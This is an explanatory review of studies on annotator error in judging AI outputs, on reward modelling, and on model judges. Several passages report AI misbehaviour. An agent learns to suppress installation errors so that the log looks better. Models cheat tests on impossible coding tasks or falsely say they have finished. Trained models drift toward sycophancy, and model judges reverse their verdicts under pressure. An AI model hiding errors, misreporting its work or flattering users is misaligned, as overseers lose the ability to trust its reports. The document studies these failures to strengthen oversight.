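An assistant that browses the web or runs commands does much of its work out of the user's sight. Lang and colleagues analyse what happens when annotators judge such work from a partial record, which is called partial observability. In their model, the annotator considers what might have happened given the record, then scores the work by averaging its value over those possibilities, weighted by how likely each seems. The annotator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but with these estimates in place of the true scores. Standard training treats the estimates as true scores, so the reward model learns how good the work looks to the annotator.

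In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The agent can suppress error messages, and the annotator sees only the log. Suppose the annotator considers a hidden failure one point worse than a visible one, and believes there is a 50% chance that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failure.

| What happened | What the log shows | True score | Score in the annotator's eyes |
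|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers and CUDA both installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| Drivers installed, CUDA not attempted | One success | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error suppressed | One success | −5 | −2 |

A log that shows only the drivers could mean that the agent stopped there, worth 1, or that it hid a failure, worth −5. An annotator who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. That is better than the −4 for an honest error message, so training on this annotator's choices favours an agent that suppresses errors. The annotator would have to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure to prefer the error message, because any remaining chance that the agent merely stopped early raises the log's expected value. When Lang and colleagues trained a small agent on a simulated annotator's choices, it switched between hiding and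 showing errors where their formula predicted.

They call this failure deceptive inflation. Compared with the best possible behaviour, the agent's work looks better to the annotator, and the annotator overestimates it more. They also derive a second failure, overjustification, in which the agent reduces the annotator's underestimation but does worse work. In a second installation task, for example, success produces no message by default. An annotator who doesn't trust that silence means success leads the agent to print a long log that the annotator would prefer not to see.

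Lang and colleagues prove that behaviour that is best according to the feedback, but not truly best, must show at least one of these two failures when compared with truly best behaviour that the feedback ranks lower. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record, that comparisons are unlimited, that optimisation is perfect and that the annotator averages correctly over possibilities. Real annotators don't reason this accurately, but Lang and colleagues expect the practical problems to be at least as bad.

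### Correcting for what annotators believe

If developers know what the annotator believed, they can build that belief into the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated annotators in four settings where standard training had failed. This approach produced the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of those three results to luck.

In the remaining setting, a version of the CUDA task, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the feedback determines only an average value for the two cases. A reward model can score success with suppressed messages very high and ordinary success low, and still fit every choice the annotator makes. Lang and colleagues call such undetectable differences the ambiguity, which remains even with unlimited data and perfect knowledge of the annotator's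 beliefs.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether code is valid or contains a security hole, because people don't form beliefs about every step an agent took. An output's true worth is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the annotator values it. The annotator's rating is calculated with the same values, but from the features the annotator believes are present.

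Suppose an annotator gives a score of 3 to a block of code that seems valid and unremarkable, but misses a security hole in it. If the annotator never notices a hole in any block, the ratings contain no information about how bad holes are, and a reward model that rewards holes fits the feedback perfectly. But if the annotator spots the hole in another valid block and gives that block −5, a hole must be worth −8, so the first block deserved −5 as well. Developers can then correct the first rating even though the annotator never realised it was wrong.

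Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The ambiguity disappears if developers can reproduce the features of every possible output by adding and subtracting, in some proportion, the sets of features that annotators believed they saw. Annotators therefore don't have to catch every fault, but they must sometimes notice each kind. This is a reason to include some outputs with easily visible faults in an experiment.

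Correcting for an annotator's mistakes requires knowing both what the annotator believed and what the output really contained. The second is hard to know, and a developer who could list every hole in every script would need annotators only to say how much holes matter. Lang and Forré suggest taking both from language models. The internal representations of a very capable model would represent the true features. The annotator's beliefs would come from the same model, prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or from an earlier and weaker version of it. They call this imitation of human beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it. It would work only if the weaker model missed the same things that people miss.

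### Giving suspect choices less weight

A cheaper approach is to trust some choices less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own value of β, based on an estimate D of the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias:

β = σ(k(θ − D)).

Here θ is the chance of bias at which a choice loses half its weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls around that level. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a weight of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. A language model supplies D by judging which of the two answers looks more biased. The estimate applies to the chosen answer, not the question, so an annotator who picks the less biased answer to a tricky question keeps nearly full weight.

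Giving biased choices less weight can correct for a mistaken majority. If three in four choices favour the biased answer, the reward model will still score the sound answer higher as long as each biased choice has less than a third of the weight of each sound choice. A single β for all comparisons cannot do this, because it changes every weight equally.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to draw out cognitive biases, each with a sound answer and a biased one. They simulated the annotators by marking the biased answer as preferred in a set share of comparisons, then trained Mistral 7B, a small open model. Before this training, the model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

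| Share of choices favouring the biased answer | Sound answers, fixed β | Sound answers, varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Training on a biased majority with fixed β almost eliminated sound answers, as expected from the voting example. Training with varying β improved the model, even when five in six choices were biased.

The improvement depended on how well the language model detected each bias. For the 21 biases where it identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, the varying β raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with the fixed β. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the detector where it tended to pick the wrong answer. The results are strong evidence that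 a good detector can protect a reward model when most annotators are misled. They are weaker evidence about real annotators, because their mistakes may not match a known bias and a polished script might mislead the detector as easily as it misleads them.

### Whether training hides errors from reviewers

These corrections all depend on a person or model recognising the fault at least some of the time. That condition may not hold when AI agents research whether the next, more capable agent is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* concludes that such research could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

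The argument's premise is that human judgement of alignment research is systematically flawed in places. Experiments use stand-ins for alignment, such as honesty tests, so people have to judge how much the results imply about behaviour after deployment. The paper's historical parallel is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. The example shows that experts can share an error for decades, but not how common such errors are in alignment research, where some work, such as running code, is easy to check.

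Agents trained for human approval learn to avoid the errors that reviewers catch, so the remaining errors are the ones that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent makes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes every error they catch, 9 of each kind remain. Subtle errors have grown from a tenth of the total to half, and reviewers now catch 50% of errors instead of 82%. The total has fallen from 100 to 18, so the higher share of subtle errors doesn't by itself make the research worse, but it does make a review that finds no errors less reassuring.

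Training could also make the research worse by creating subtle errors, because a convincing false result earns more approval than an honest failure. The CUDA example shows how this can happen, and the experiments on annotator error described later address whether it happens with real annotators. As evidence from models of the time, the paper reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misreport their work on hard tasks, but they don't show that reviewers fail to notice. The paper acknowledges that many such errors are easy to catch for now. It proposes a more direct test, in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with an agent's help.

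The paper also predicts that agents' errors will look unlike human ones, so reviewers who are used to human mistakes will miss them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. This premise is the least secure, since a strange error can just as easily stand out as go unnoticed. If it is right, though, it also counts against Lang and Forré's idea of using a weaker model to imitate what annotators overlook.

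A stronger premise is that errors in different pieces of research are correlated. Suppose ten papers all conclude that an agent is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the chances are independent, all ten are misleading about once in ten million cases. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, they are all misleading in one case in five. Human researchers share assumptions too, but agents that also share weights and training data probably have more of their errors in common. Adding papers then helps little, just as adding annotators helps little when the same polished answer misleads them all.

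In most sciences, later results expose such errors. The paper's last main premise is that alignment has no safe way to do this, because developers could discover a mistake by deploying a dangerous system. A comment on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) similarly argues that capabilities researchers can ultimately check their work against objective measures such as revenue and can try again after failures, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. The premise is convincing for mistakes that only a very powerful system would reveal, but less so for mistakes that already appear in weaker systems, where developers can observe and correct them. How much this helps depends on whether methods that work on weaker systems keep working on stronger ones, and the paper warns that they may not.

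Together, the premises support the claim that these failures could happen. The paper makes the stronger claim that agents are likely to produce research that looks convincing but contains undetected systematic errors. Its evidence doesn't yet establish how likely that is.

### Who decides what people value

It is less clear what a correction should aim at for questions of values. Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences that bias obscures, and they admit that letting a language model overrule people's stated choices risks paternalism. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is good for puzzles about probability, which have right answers, but weaker for matters of taste or morality.

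Sophie Bridgers, who co-wrote *Human-AI Complementarity*, argued about this with a critic in the comments on the essay. They agreed that people are by definition the source of information about human values. Bridgers concluded that developers should help people judge better by choosing and training them carefully, giving them time to deliberate, and using AI to counter their biases. She gave the example of writing a constitution for an AI system. People would debate a series of questions, the AI would use their answers to draft a constitution and show how it would apply, and they would criticise the draft. The AI could object if their criticisms contradicted one another.

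The critic thought this would fail as a main plan. People are not very consistent even in neutral conditions, and their conclusions depend on what they have read and how someone frames the arguments. Some may also see snap judgements as an important part of being human rather than errors to remove. The critic instead wanted AI to learn a notion of human values that is robust to people's inconsistency and disagreement. An AI that was good enough at prediction could predict what a committee would say about a proposal and use that as the committee's feedback, without the committee having to meet. The critic thought this would be safer, since an AI could manipulate a real committee.

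Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the AI had learned the right values or that its predictions were accurate. People would have to keep checking, because values change and an AI might behave differently once deployed. She accepted that people could be less involved if the checks went well.

Choices alone don't reveal how people err, so showing that an AI has corrected for their inconsistency requires some outside standard. Checking a sample of its predictions against real committees' decisions would provide one without requiring a meeting for every decision. But it would show only that the AI can predict those committees. The members might have reached a different answer if they had read different books or heard the arguments in another order, and neither side offered a way to tell which answer would be right.

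## Agreement studies: model judgments against human labels

Most experiments test whether a model labels outputs as people do, without settling which answer is right. Researchers sample some outputs, have several people label each one, and measure how often those people agree with one another and how often the model agrees with them. The model's agreement rate means little without the human rate. For example, 75% agreement between a model and annotators is a good result if the annotators agree with one another on 73% of outputs, but a poor one if they agree on 95%.

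### Setting up the comparison

The choice of which outputs to label affects the result. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that write messages for a user after looking through sources such as email and calendars. Annotators compared two drafts and marked whether each leaked something private or omitted something the task needed. To find hard cases, the researchers kept a pair only if three language models all found both drafts sensible and all flagged at least one as a leak. The resulting set contained many leaks, but few that people notice and models miss.

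Annotators also have to judge independently, so researchers usually hide which system wrote an output and how anyone else labelled it. In a study by Tamber and colleagues, 599 annotators submitted labels and written reasons before seeing an AI-generated list of the details in each draft. The list contained no verdict, and annotators could then revise their answers.

Agreement among human annotators depends heavily on whether they rate independently. In SummEval, a 2021 benchmark of machine-written summaries, three experts rated each summary twice, and the second time they could see their colleagues' first scores. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71, as Narayanan notes. Five crowdworkers rated the same summaries once, without seeing anyone's scores, and reached 0.49, which was higher than the experts' first round. A second round can correct slips, but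 it can also spread one expert's mistake to the others.

Finally, several people must label the same outputs. Tamber and colleagues collected at least three annotations for each test item, and more when there was no clear majority. Pairs of annotators agreed on leaks 78% of the time (kappa 0.56) and on omissions 76% of the time (kappa only 0.12). Annotators marked 16.5% of drafts as omitting something, so most of their agreement on omissions could be chance. They also saw the two drafts without the records the agent had read, so they mostly noticed a missing detail when the other draft included it.

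### Summaries, instructions and chatbots, 2020 to 2023

In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Nisan Stiennon trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using people's choices between pairs of summaries. Because annotators in an earlier OpenAI project had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor, Stiennon's team trained its annotators more closely and checked their choices against its own. Annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Readers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these choices to human-written ones in 61% of comparisons. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

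In that study, "intent" meant the researchers' own idea of a good summary. In 2022, InstructGPT's developers extended the method to requests of every kind and used annotators' preferences as their main measure of whether the model followed the user's intent. That August, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* described a wider programme to make AI follow human intent by training it with human feedback and helping people evaluate it.

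In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, which used a model as an annotator. They asked six chatbots 80 two-part questions, then had both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

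| Study | People with one another | Model with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries, 2020 | 67% | 67% (reward model) |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 73% | 70% (reward model, new annotators) |
| MT-Bench, 2023, without ties | 81% | 85% (GPT-4 as judge) |

A judge can match people more often than they match one another if it makes fewer random errors than they do. Suppose that one answer in each MT-Bench pair really is better and that all errors are independent. By the agreement formula given earlier, people who match one another 81% of the time are each right about 89% of the time, and a judge that matches them 85% of the time is right about 94% of the time. But if the judge and the annotators shared a bias toward confident answers, they could produce the same figures while being right less often.

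Zheng's team found that GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% when two chatbots were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better, so the average depends on which chatbots researchers pair. On a small set of maths questions, GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 comparisons, often because a wrong answer it was shown misled it on problems it could solve alone. It misjudged three when given a worked solution to compare against. People shown GPT-4 verdicts that differed from their own called those verdicts reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. They may have noticed their own mistakes, or the model may have persuaded them, a risk discussed in the next section.

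### One judge, two panels

SummEval allows a test that few datasets do, because its makers released the experts' and crowdworkers' scores separately. Each of 16 systems summarised the same 100 news articles, and both panels scored all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Narayanan had a single judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, score them too, and calculated these correlations:

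| Quality | Judge with experts | Judge with crowdworkers | Experts with crowdworkers | One expert with the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

The judge's quality probably doesn't explain its low correlation with crowdworkers, because the experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did. A stronger judge didn't help either. Across six versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, with one dip at 3 billion, but average correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05.

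Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they were not answering at random. Narayanan found that 11% to 16% of the variation in their scores depended on which article a summary came from. Only about 1% depended on which system wrote it, no more than chance would produce. The system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores. The crowdworkers' scores are therefore almost useless for choosing among the 16 systems, though the experts' scores would help.

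That makes the experts the better panel for ranking systems, but it doesn't show that their scores are correct. Narayanan ruled out two explanations for the gap, summary length and a tendency to give a summary similar marks for every quality, but did not find the cause. The panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, because only the experts had a second round. In a 2021 study of machine translation, professional translators and crowdworkers also ranked systems substantially differently.

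### Panels from two cultures

An expert might reasonably claim to judge summaries better than a crowdworker. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used questions on which neither of its two panels, one American and one mainland Chinese, could claim to know better. The study used 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture, half with American and half with mainland Chinese subjects, and asked for opinions on a five-point scale. For example, convenience-store food suggests low quality to many Americans but fresh, reliable meals to many people in mainland China. Five annotators from each culture rated every image, and all ten knew both cultures well.

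Each panel was internally consistent, with an alpha of 0.86 among the American annotators and 0.74 among the Chinese. But the correlation between the panels' average ratings was −0.12, and the averages differed by 1.77 points on a typical image. Both panels placed the American subjects firmly at the American end of a separate scale and the Chinese subjects at the other, so they recognised the same things in the images and disagreed only about how good those things were.

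Lee and colleagues then compared six model judges, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones, with both panels.

| Images | Average distance from US panel | Average distance from Chinese panel |
|---|---|---|
| American subjects | 0.87 points | 1.10 points |
| Chinese subjects | 1.83 points | 0.94 points |

Much of the judges' apparent agreement with the Chinese panel on Chinese subjects comes from how they use the scale. They gave a score of 1 or 2 in only 6% to 16% of ratings, and in at most 24% of ratings on the 213 images that the American panel rated 2 or lower. A judge that rarely gives low scores will be closer to whichever panel is more generous, which on the disputed images was usually the Chinese one.

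Scale use doesn't fully explain the judges' tilt towards the Chinese panel. When the researchers told the judges to answer as an American would, the judges' ratings moved towards the American panel's, but five of the six still gave Chinese subjects ratings closer to the Chinese panel's. Showing each judge five images with a panel's ratings didn't correct the tilt and sometimes made it worse. The country of a judge's developer shifted the balance between the panels by only about a tenth of a point.

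The researchers picked images that would divide the panels, so the size of the split doesn't indicate how much panels would disagree on ordinary tasks. A small repeat with 30 pairs of real photographs showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Even so, the result counts against merging annotators from different groups into one average, because a judge's agreement with that average would depend on how many people came from each group. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting agreement with each panel separately.

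### When annotators barely agree

Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, looked for a way to evaluate AI-generated research questions without asking people to judge them. A system reads astronomy papers published up to a cutoff date and writes questions, which nobody may edit afterwards. Papers published after the cutoff show whether astronomers pursued the questions. One question challenged a report that the planet HD 209458b has unusually little water, and three later analyses refuted that report.

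Mao had two human annotators and five models judge, for 90 items, whether later papers answered an earlier question, partly addressed it, posed it again without settling it, or ignored it. The two humans worked independently and blind, and kappa between them was only 0.17. Kappa between each model and one of the humans, a professional annotator, ranged from 0.17 to 0.26, so every model agreed with that annotator at least as well as the other human did. The most advanced models agreed with one another far more, with a kappa of 0.60.

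Comparing the models only with each other would have made the labels seem more than three times as reliable. The models may have agreed so well because they share training data. Mao blames the categories rather than the judges for the models' failure to match people. The low agreement between the two people supports this, though two people and 90 items give only a rough estimate. Comparisons between systems were more reliable, because three different judges ranked the systems in the same order wherever Mao checked the paper's main claims. The share of questions that later papers "answered" depends much more on the judge.

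In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. The messages varied in severity and in how openly the writer described the problem. All three psychiatrists used the same instructions and rubric, which covered eight aspects of safety and quality.

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the commonly accepted minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses to suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage, and least about responses to attention deficit disorder. On one aspect, alpha was −0.20, meaning that the psychiatrists agreed less than they would have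 by chance.

Some annotators consistently scored higher than others, with average gaps of up to 1.69 points on the five-point scale. In interviews, each gave a coherent reason for their scores. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave weight to the person's culture. If one annotator gives a response 5 and another gives it 1, the average is 3, even though neither thought the response was middling.

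Jafari and colleagues argue that more annotators can't resolve this kind of disagreement. A larger panel would show how common each approach is, which three people cannot, and give a more stable average. But a model trained towards that average might still follow an approach that no psychiatrist would choose. Psychiatrists disagree even when they can examine the patient. In trials of the current American diagnostic manual, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, so low agreement about a single typed message is not very surprising.

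When annotators disagree on principle, developers can learn more from their reasons than from their scores. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from OpenAI, pairs contested prompts with rubrics that record why a crowd preferred one response to another. Scores based on those rubrics predicted held-out human rankings. The rubrics also let developers choose openly which reasons to act on, instead of leaving that choice implicit in an average.

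### Errors in the answer key

Psychiatrists disagree partly over values, but experts also get facts wrong. Developers compare leading models using Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions with answers supplied by specialists. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI for science, audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. An AI agent searched the literature for evidence on each answer, and human experts checked a sample. FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers, plus or minus four percentage points.

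The official answer to one question, about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting about a millisecond, and chemists expect it to be solid at room temperature. According to FutureHouse, the exam's reviewers did not have to fully check a question's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

The way the exam's makers chose questions also increased the share of wrong official answers. They admitted a question only if leading models failed to give the official answer, which is likely when that answer is wrong. If specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and models give the official answer to 80% of the other 950 but to none of the 50, the filter removes 760 sound questions and no faulty ones. The filter alone then raises the share of wrong answers from 5% to about 21%.

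After the audit, the exam's makers ran their own expert review of the biology, chemistry and health questions. Reviewers disagreed with about 18% of the answers, well below FutureHouse's estimate. If 18% of a subject's answers are wrong, a model that knows the subject perfectly would score about 82%, and one that scored higher would probably be repeating mistakes in the answer key. FutureHouse published a smaller set of questions whose answers had passed its checks, and the exam's makers set up a rolling version to incorporate corrections.

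### Showing a judge the annotators' reasons

If a model judge disagrees with human annotators because it lacks information about their criteria, showing it some of their labels should help. Tamber and colleagues tested this on privacy, where, in their view, human judgement partly defines what counts as a violation. They carefully labelled 60 drafts themselves as a reference. Four model judges then labelled the same drafts with varying access to the annotators' labels and written reasons. The table gives the judges' average kappa with the reference labels.

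| What the judge saw | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Annotations of the other draft in the pair | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Annotations of both drafts | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| No judge: the annotators' majority label | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The second row is the fairest test, because a judge in real use has to assess messages that nobody has annotated. In that row, judges did clearly better after reading people's reasons about a similar message. Judges in the third row could improve by copying the labels they were shown. The score of the strongest judge, GPT-5.5, rose from 0.59 to 0.67 after it saw annotations of the other draft, then fell back to 0.59 when it also saw annotations of the draft it was judging. It may have deferred to annotators who were wrong, though with only 60 drafts the drop could also be chance.

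The annotations also increased agreement between the judges. On new messages, average kappa between pairs of judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks. This is weaker evidence of improvement, since judges that have read the same notes will tend to agree whether or not the notes are right. The reference labels are also limited because they record how the researchers read each situation, and another careful group might label some situations differently.

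Tamber and colleagues also trained small agents using rewards from a judge that reads annotations. For one agent with 4 billion parameters, this training raised the share of messages with neither a leak nor an omission from 19% to 33%. Using a conventional reward model, trained on the annotators' preferences and leak labels, raised it only to 26%. The researchers had left omission labels out of that model's training because those labels were too rare to be reliable. The agent trained with the conventional model leaked about as little as the other, but it omitted needed details in 62% of messages, up from 53% before training.

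### What a panel can vouch for

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) described three approaches: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. Agreement with annotators, which was the main measure for InstructGPT, is not one of the three. OpenAI also discusses whether models notice that they are being tested, which annotators would struggle to detect by rating outputs. But each approach requires deciding which behaviour counts as a failure. If a model makes those decisions, its developers need some human labels or known facts to check it against.

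A good agreement study can show that a model judge can stand in for a particular panel on a particular question. In Narayanan's figures for SummEval, the judge's correlation with the expert panel on relevance was almost the same as one expert's with the other two, so replacing an expert with the judge would probably change little. On consistency, which measures whether a summary sticks to the facts in its source, the judge's correlation was 0.61 and a single expert's was 0.93, so the same replacement would reduce agreement substantially. The experts had seen one another's scores, which raises their correlations somewhat but is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

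Higher agreement doesn't show that the panel captured what the user wanted. Nobody on either SummEval panel had asked for a summary, and a reader deciding whether to read the whole article might value different things from one who wanted to avoid reading it. To test a panel on intent, researchers would have to ask the people who made the requests to judge the outputs after using them, then compare their verdicts with the panel's. The shop owner, for example, could probably tell whether the script had kept the newest addresses only after a few letters had gone to the old ones.

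## Experiments on how annotators err, and what training does with the errors

Agreement studies can show that annotators disagree, but usually not what misled them. To find out, researchers alter one feature of an output, such as its tone, and check whether the labels change when they shouldn't. In other experiments, researchers train a model on flawed labels or scores and examine what it learns.

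### Confident wording and agreeable answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers then marked each output for faults. Because the instruction might also change how many errors the outputs contained, the researchers labelled 300 examples of each error type themselves. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, although they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The shortfall was larger for assertive outputs than for hesitant ones. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased.

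First impressions seem to have affected the labels too. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a request with a response to a different one. Crowdworkers marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. When a separate group gave overall scores, a refusal to answer lowered the score much more than a factual error did, so a single quality score can hide the factual errors that a developer most wants to find.

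Annotators may also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data by 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

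Training can enlarge even a six-point advantage. If annotators choose the agreeable answer 56% of the time when all else is equal, the reward model will score it slightly higher, and training a language model to maximise that score can push the model towards giving the agreeable answer every time.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a direct test with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between a response that explained the user's mistake and one that endorsed it. The researchers had picked the endorsement from 4,096 attempts to make it as convincing as possible. People tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher for 45% of the hardest ones.

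Two forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning against that reward model. But using the same reward model to pick the best of several responses from another model reduced two of the three forms that the researchers measured. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can't be its only cause.

Later work supports the narrower claim that annotators reward agreement for its own sake in some parts of the data. The size of those parts depends on the subject and on how the labels were collected. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate, and an annotator who prefers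 agreement with a user who is right hasn't made a mistake.

### Defending a choice they never made

In a 2005 experiment, psychologists asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for choices they had not made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether this effect, called choice blindness, extends to the comparisons used in RLHF.

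Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After each of ten of these choices, they saw a new page with one response, described as the one they had selected as better, and were asked why they chose it. On four of the ten pages, the response was the one they had rejected. The pages had no A or B label and did not show the other response. The participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

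| What the participant wrote after a swap | Share |
|---|---|
| This is not the response I chose | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped response | 21% |
| Praise too vague to match to either | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen a response that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other response, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

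The 91% figure probably overstates how many swaps people failed to notice. About a third of the explanations still matched the original choice, and nine people who had not objected to any swap described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu replies that the distinction doesn't matter to a developer, who gets the same label whether an annotator misses the swap or notices it and stays silent. But 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because ordinary annotation does not involve secret swaps and these swaps occurred after people had chosen. The study is better evidence that a sensible written reason does not prove the annotator held the preference firmly, or at all. This is a problem for methods that train judges on annotators' reasons.

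Wu then tried a similar trick on fifteen model judges. Each judge chose one response from each of 200 pairs and gave its reasons, then received a friendly message that assumed it had chosen the other response. Nine judges accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4% and 33% of the time. Unlike the people, the judges still had access to their earlier answers. When those answers contained only a letter and no reasons, four judges accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest increase, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still corrected the claim almost every time.

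Open pressure was much more effective. In another version, the message stated the judge's choice correctly but called the other response much better and asked the judge to reconsider. A coding error invalidated this test for two judges. The other thirteen switched their choice in a median of 91.4% of cases. They included GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so rates for current models may differ. This is a reason to keep the researcher's opinion out of prompts for model judges.

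### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To test how much unstable preferences could harm reward models, Wu reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's preference data and trained two small reward models on the result. Wu measured the damage by the margin, the average amount by which a reward model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the margin of the 86-million-parameter model, while reversing about 33% halved that of the 2-billion-parameter model.

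Accuracy fell much less. The smaller model picked the preferred response 0.9 percentage points less often with 10% of labels reversed, and 4.5 points less often with 30% reversed. Wu warns that developers who monitor accuracy alone would miss the problem. Much of this pattern is expected, though, because random errors weaken a preference without reversing it, as they do with win rates. If annotators prefer response A 88% of the time and a random 30% of labels are reversed, the gap in scores shrinks from 2 to about 0.6, but A still scores higher.

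Errors did more harm when they were concentrated on close decisions than when they were random. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with about 20% when the same share was reversed at random. Wu chose close pairs because the model judges were more easily misled when their preferences were weak. No one has tested whether human annotators' errors are concentrated in the same way.

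Finally, Wu used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen responses with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as more labels were reversed and vanished at 50%, where the labels carry no information about quality. Yet the damaged model's own scores for its choices kept rising as it chose from more responses, because the maximum of a larger set tends to be higher, so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady progress. The smaller reward model trained on 50% reversed labels had also come to favour longer responses, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score.

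### One label for many sentences

Long outputs can also lead to errors, because a single label has to cover many claims. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on averaging bias came up earlier, studied four sets of summaries in which each summary has one label for whether it is faithful to its source. They had five open models judge every sentence, then combined the judgements either by a strict rule, which gives a three-sentence summary with one error a score of 0, or by averaging, which gives it 0.67.

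The averages matched the existing labels better than the strict rule did for all five models on two of the four sets, and for three of the five models on the other two. The differences were modest. On one of the clearer sets, the most accurate model's correlation with the labels was 0.24 under averaging and 0.19 under the strict rule.

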